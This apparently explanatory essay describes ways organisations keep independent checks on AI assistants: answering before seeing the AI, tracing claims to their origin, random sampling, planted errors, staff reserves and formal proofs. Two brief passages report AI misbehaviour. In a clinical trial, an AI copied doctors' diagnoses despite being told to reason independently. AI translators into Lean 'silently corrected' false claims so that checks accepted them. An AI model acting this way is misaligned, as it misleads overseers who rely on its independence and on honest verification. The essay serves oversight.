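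A team may cover fewer sources even if each worker reads more. Five analysts who each find three reports on their own can read up to 15 different reports between them. If the assistant gives all five the same five links, each analyst reads more, but the team sees only five reports. Lee and colleagues mention related earlier findings that people with access to generative AI produced a less varied set of results for the same task than people without it.

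### Errors before and after adoption

None of the surveys or experiments above measured whether an organisation makes more or fewer mistakes in total after its staff start asking an assistant first. Blanchard and colleagues say that studies of people using an organisation's own AI adviser in real settings are rare, and that researchers have not yet established whether such advisers reduce scrutiny compared with ordinary search or other sources.

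An organisation's error log lists only the errors that somebody caught, so it cannot show whether an assistant has reduced the number that reach clients. Suppose a firm's staff make 100 errors a month and colleagues catch 80 of them, so that 20 reach clients. An assistant then halves the number of errors to 50, but colleagues who trust it catch only 40% of those. The log now shows 20 errors instead of 80, but the number that reach clients has risen from 20 to 30.

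If colleagues had gone on catching 80%, only ten errors would have reached clients. The firm in this example is better off as long as its staff still catch more than 60% of the errors. To find out whether they do, it would need people who do not use the assistant to recheck a random sample of finished work. They would have to use the same method before and after the assistant is introduced, or compare departments that adopt it at different times.

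## Methods for keeping a check independent

Staff who ask an AI assistant first tend to let their other sources lapse unless somebody sets up a procedure to keep them. These procedures range from ones that cost almost nothing to ones that need a permanent budget, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's

In the simplest procedure, a person examines the case and enters an answer before the software shows the AI's. The person may still change their mind, but the organisation keeps both their original and revised answers. The software can flag cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's, much like the alarm the NTSB wanted for ships with two receivers.

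In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having radiologists give a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with each image, and eight gave a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second.

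The AI flagged any finding it rated at least 60% likely, so comparing findings just above and just below that cut-off gives a sharper test of the flag's influence. A finding rated at 62% is hardly more likely to be real than one rated at 58%, but radiologists who saw the flags immediately reported 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and only 20% of those just below it. For those who gave an initial answer before seeing the flags, the figures were 40% and 25%, so the flag seems to have influenced them about half as much.

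Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although times varied so widely that the experiment could have missed a modest difference. They were also about equally accurate, at 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, answering first helped when the AI was wrong and hurt slightly when the AI was right.

However, the radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, even though the AI alone was right 94% of the time. An organisation that wants to benefit from both opinions therefore needs some form of arbitration, as in breast screening.

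Other experiments suggest that answering first protects people from bad advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers judged 12 classroom scenarios, and the AI's advice was misleading in half of them. Those who made a judgment before seeing the advice were less swayed by it when it was misleading. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided under time pressure whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. In 31 cases they had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and they abandoned their answer in only two. In another 12 cases the wrong recommendation appeared before they had answered, and they chose wrongly in six. People who answer late may be less sure to begin with, so the order probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

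An organisation has to keep the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's, because the person's final answer is no longer independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's figure almost as much weight in their final estimates as their own first reading, and relied on it more under time pressure. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial looked at each mammogram without the AI's marks before looking at it with them. A first look like this can be used for comparison only if the reader writes down a conclusion before seeing the marks.

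Having people answer before they see the AI's answer can reduce accuracy when the AI is more accurate than they are. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, those without AI scored 75%, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. Chance could explain the difference between the two groups that used AI. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better than those who answered before seeing it, by about 9 percentage points. The AI alone scored 87%.

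The AI in that trial also copied the doctors, even though it had been instructed to reason independently. Its diagnoses fully matched the clinician's initial three in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*. The obvious remedy is to keep the doctor's answer from the AI until it has given its own.

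People who have committed to an answer may also defend it out of pride. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which people could revise their answers after seeing recommendations from an AI they knew to be 85% accurate. When researchers made participants more conscious of their image, they followed the AI less often and kept answers of their own that were right only about 25% of the time.

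More demanding procedures take longer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), people took 48.5 seconds per decision when the AI helped them test hypotheses and 28.9 seconds when it recommended an answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly.

Anyone can apply the same principle by reading a source before its summary. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's ratings more when they came before the reviews than when they came after. The reviews had the same influence in either order.

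### Counting origins instead of documents

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to buy a warehouse, and three documents state that the site has not flooded in 30 years. Someone asks each author where the claim came from and traces it back to a person who saw the site or to a record made at the time.

| Document | Where its author got the claim | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyor's memo | An AI assistant's summary of the council's flood records | AI summary |
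| Slides for the board | The surveyor's memo | AI summary |
| Insurance application | The slides | AI summary |

Suppose the firm starts out thinking a past flood is as likely as not, and that a source of this kind reports "no floods" 90% of the time when that is true and 10% of the time when it is false. Each independent report of "no floods" then multiplies the odds that the site has stayed dry by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three independent reports would make the odds 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, or a 99.9% chance. But the three documents have one origin, so the odds are only 9 to 1, or 90%.

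A neighbour who has worked next door for 30 years would be a second, independent source. If the neighbour is equally reliable and also reports no floods, the odds rise to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. Phoning the neighbour therefore adds evidence, while the slides and the insurance application add none. Reading the council's records would be better still, because it would show whether the AI had left out a flood.

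Treating many results from one system as independent evidence can be a serious mistake, as the British Post Office scandal shows. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). Hundreds of apparent shortfalls were far weaker evidence of widespread theft if one system had produced them all. It was also unlikely that so many branch managers had turned to crime.

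Tracing a claim may take minutes while its author is available and hours after the author has left, so it makes sense to trace only the claims that a decision depends on. Tracing can also fail, because authors forget where they read something and a linked page may itself be a rewritten AI answer. If nobody can establish a claim's origin, it is safer to treat that origin as shared. Even two separate origins can be wrong for the same reason, for example if the council and the neighbour both began keeping track after the last flood.

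### Checking a random sample

Even a modest random sample of an assistant's answers can reveal common errors. A checker works out the right answer to each sampled question from original sources, without using the assistant, and only then compares it with the assistant's answer.

If 1% of answers are wrong, each randomly chosen answer has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that 300 of them are all right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So checking 300 answers gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

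| Share of answers that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If checkers find nothing wrong in 300 answers, the error rate is probably below 1%, but it could easily be 0.5%. If they find three errors, the best estimate is 1%, with a plausible range from about 0.2% to 2.9%. At ten minutes each, 300 checks take 50 hours. If the checkers notice only 80% of errors, they need about 373 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

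Random sampling is a poor way to find rare but serious errors. Suppose a hospital pharmacy gets 10,000 answers a month, of which 200 concern doses for children, and two of those 200 are dangerously wrong. A random sample of 300 has only about a 6% chance of including either one. Checking all 200 answers about children's doses takes less work and includes both dangerous ones. The pharmacy still needs the random sample, because targeted checks cover only the dangers somebody thought of in advance.

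Samples also have to include answers in which the AI found nothing. Anthropic reported that its AI model Mythos Preview had identified 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated as serious. Experts, mostly from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic projected from this that the full list contained nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is sound if the assessed flaws were typical of the rest, which random selection would make likely. But the experts cannot learn how many flaws the model missed by assessing the ones it reported. Someone would have to search code in which it had reported none.

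### Planting known errors

An airport security officer may examine X-ray images of bags for years without seeing a bomb, so a manager cannot tell from the absence of alarms whether the officer is looking carefully. *Threat image projection* inserts stored images of weapons and other forbidden items into the X-rays of real bags. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* explains that a computer records how many of these items the officer reports, which gives a detection rate.

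An office could test its review of AI-written reports by planting errors in them. An editor changes a figure or a name in some of the reports, keeps a list of the changes and sends the reports through the usual review. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, they are probably catching about 60% of the real ones. If they also correct 30 real errors, there were probably about 50, including about 20 that they missed and that an ordinary error log would not record.

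Planted errors can also show when people stop looking carefully. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study of threat image data from airports in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, by only 2% at first and then faster. EU rules allow officers to examine images for only 20 minutes at a time.

Judging one person fairly takes many planted errors. A reviewer who catches 12 out of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the range narrows to between 53% and 67%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample and using a large library of images that represent the items officers have to find. Most offices would learn something useful about a department long before they could compare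 individuals.

The planted errors must also resemble real ones. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, by Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, notes that some projected threats look artificial, which may undermine the method. Officers might learn to recognise a badly inserted image without getting better at recognising a bomb. An office can reduce this problem by reusing mistakes that its assistant has made. Before a report reaches a client, the office must also remove any planted errors that reviewers missed.

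Airports use the method both to measure detection and to improve it. Reviewers who know that some reports contain planted errors have a reason to keep checking even when the assistant seems never to make mistakes.

### Keeping people and records that can work without the assistant

A reserve consists of people who can do the work without the AI and records they can read without it. The organisation chooses the tasks where an unnoticed failure would do the most damage, keeps the original documents as well as the AI's summaries, and gives named people regular cases to handle unaided. Somebody also has to check that they are working unaided. The pilot of the *Rosco Poplar* had his own portable navigation unit, but he had plugged it into the ship's faulty GPS, so it was not an independent check.

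Suppose an assistant cuts the time for a case from 60 minutes to 20, and the organisation still has people handle 5% of cases by hand. The average rises from 20 minutes to 22, which adds 10% to the labour but keeps most of the saving. If the organisation handles 6,000 cases a year and chooses the 5% at random, staff do 300 by hand. The assistant can answer the same 300 separately, so they also serve as the random sample for comparing its answers with those of staff. Staff must investigate the differences, since many will be their own mistakes.

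There is little direct evidence on how much practice preserves a skill. The colonoscopy studies disagree about whether experienced doctors lose any skill by using AI. Kahn and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. They conclude that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on training and procedures. They describe the Army's approach as biased towards the system and the Navy's towards the human.

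Accidents have resulted both from following automation's incorrect directions, as Patriot operators did, and from a bias against automation, as in the AEGIS case. Training people to work without a machine can therefore make them too ready to dismiss it. Practice sessions should include cases in which the assistant is right and the person's first impression is wrong.

Like aviation's ground beacons, a reserve is easy to cut from a budget. Even if it stays funded, it can weaken if its members retire and their replacements have only ever worked with the assistant.

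### Proofs that a machine can check

Some answers come in a form that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced them. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing such proofs is an ideal job for language models. It doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

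Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if any crash it. The project converted these tests into exact statements that the program would not crash on any input up to 64 MB, including inputs the tests had never tried, and Claude then proved the statements.

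The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker called Rocq checks every line, so no one has to. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

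A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether it is the right statement to prove. Claude's no-crash proofs cover 239 entry points into software libraries and a simplified model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A library that never crashes can still calculate the wrong result. The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, so they don't automatically apply to the same library on a laptop with a different processor.

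*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program, or whether the *specification*, the exact statement of what the program should do, matches what people want. When researchers asked Claude to specify how a particular database system worked, it essentially reproduced the specification in a well-known paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with the actual system.

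*FaithformBench* (2026) includes an example of a false claim that became provable when an AI translated it into the language of the proof checker Lean. The claim was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. The AI added a condition that x must be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the translated claim. This is called "silent correction", and Tolmach and Klaus report that it was worst in the translators that were best at handling correct statements.

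Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often translations into Lean go wrong. Their best-equipped AI agent produced valid Lean for 87.2% of 227 university-level statements, but only 57.7% passed a test of whether they kept the original meaning. The test used two AI judges from different model families. In a random audit, its verdicts matched those of the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time, and it mostly erred by rejecting good translations. The true share of faithful translations may therefore be somewhat higher than 57.7%.

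A misstated theorem can do more damage if it enters a shared library, because other people then build proofs on it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) warns that the error spreads to all of those proofs. They may look like separate results, but they share an origin, like the three documents about the warehouse.

Assumptions in a proof can also hide a bug. SP1 Hypercube is software that imitates a RISC-V processor and produces evidence that a program ran correctly. Two companies proved that its core instructions followed the official RISC-V specification. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that one of these instructions, a jump, skipped a required step that adjusts the destination address. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the unadjusted address was already a multiple of four, which excluded the cases where the missing step mattered. An independent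 suite of 64 tests exposed the error. Its practical effect may be small, because ordinary programs almost never produce the addresses that the proof excluded.

People can reduce these risks by taking the statement to be proved from someone other than the proof's author. When Claude produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version already in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, according to Anthropic. This works for a famous theorem, but most business software has no agreed specification to compare against. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends saying which properties of a program have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

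The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a team of AI agents a little under two weeks. As proofs get easier to produce, most of the human work lies in deciding what to prove and reading the specification carefully. Many questions, such as whether a supplier will survive the year, can't be stated as something to prove. But simpler checks also let people verify information without trusting whoever supplied it. Anyone can add up an invoice, search a transcript for a quotation or look up a court case.

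### Where a second path is worth its cost

A second path is worth paying for when the harm it would prevent exceeds its cost. For a single answer, the expected saving is:

p × c × (1 − s) × L

A check is worth up to p × c × (1 − s) × L per answer, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, c is the share of errors that the check catches, s is the share that would come to light in time for someone to undo them, and L is the loss from an error that nobody catches. Suppose p is 1%, c is 80% and L is $50,000. If no errors would come to light in time, the check is worth up to 0.01 × 0.8 × $50,000 = $400 per answer. If 90% of them would, it is worth up to $40. A less independent check is worth less. For example, a second AI that catches only a fifth of the first one's errors would be worth up to $100 in the first case and $10 in the second.

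Most organisations don't know these figures precisely, but they can still ask how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it and how soon someone would notice it.

| Use of the assistant | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? | When it would show | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a shop's opening hours | A wasted trip | Yes | The same day | None |
| Sorting internal emails | Some delay | Yes | Usually within days | A small random sample |
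| Quoting someone in an article | Damage to a reputation | Partly | When someone complains, if ever | Search the source for every quotation |
| Paying a supplier's new bank account | The whole payment | Often not | Weeks later | Phone the supplier on a number already on file |
| Clearing a woman after breast screening | Later treatment of a cancer | No | Up to several years later | A human reading recorded before the AI's |

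The rule is to keep a second, independent way to check answers wherever an error would do serious harm, be hard to undo and take a long time to show. Checking a sample of answers is enough where mistakes are minor or show up quickly. A good record does not justify an exception for the most serious decisions. After 300 checks without an error, the assistant could still be wrong almost once in every hundred answers, which is too often if one wrong answer could kill somebody.
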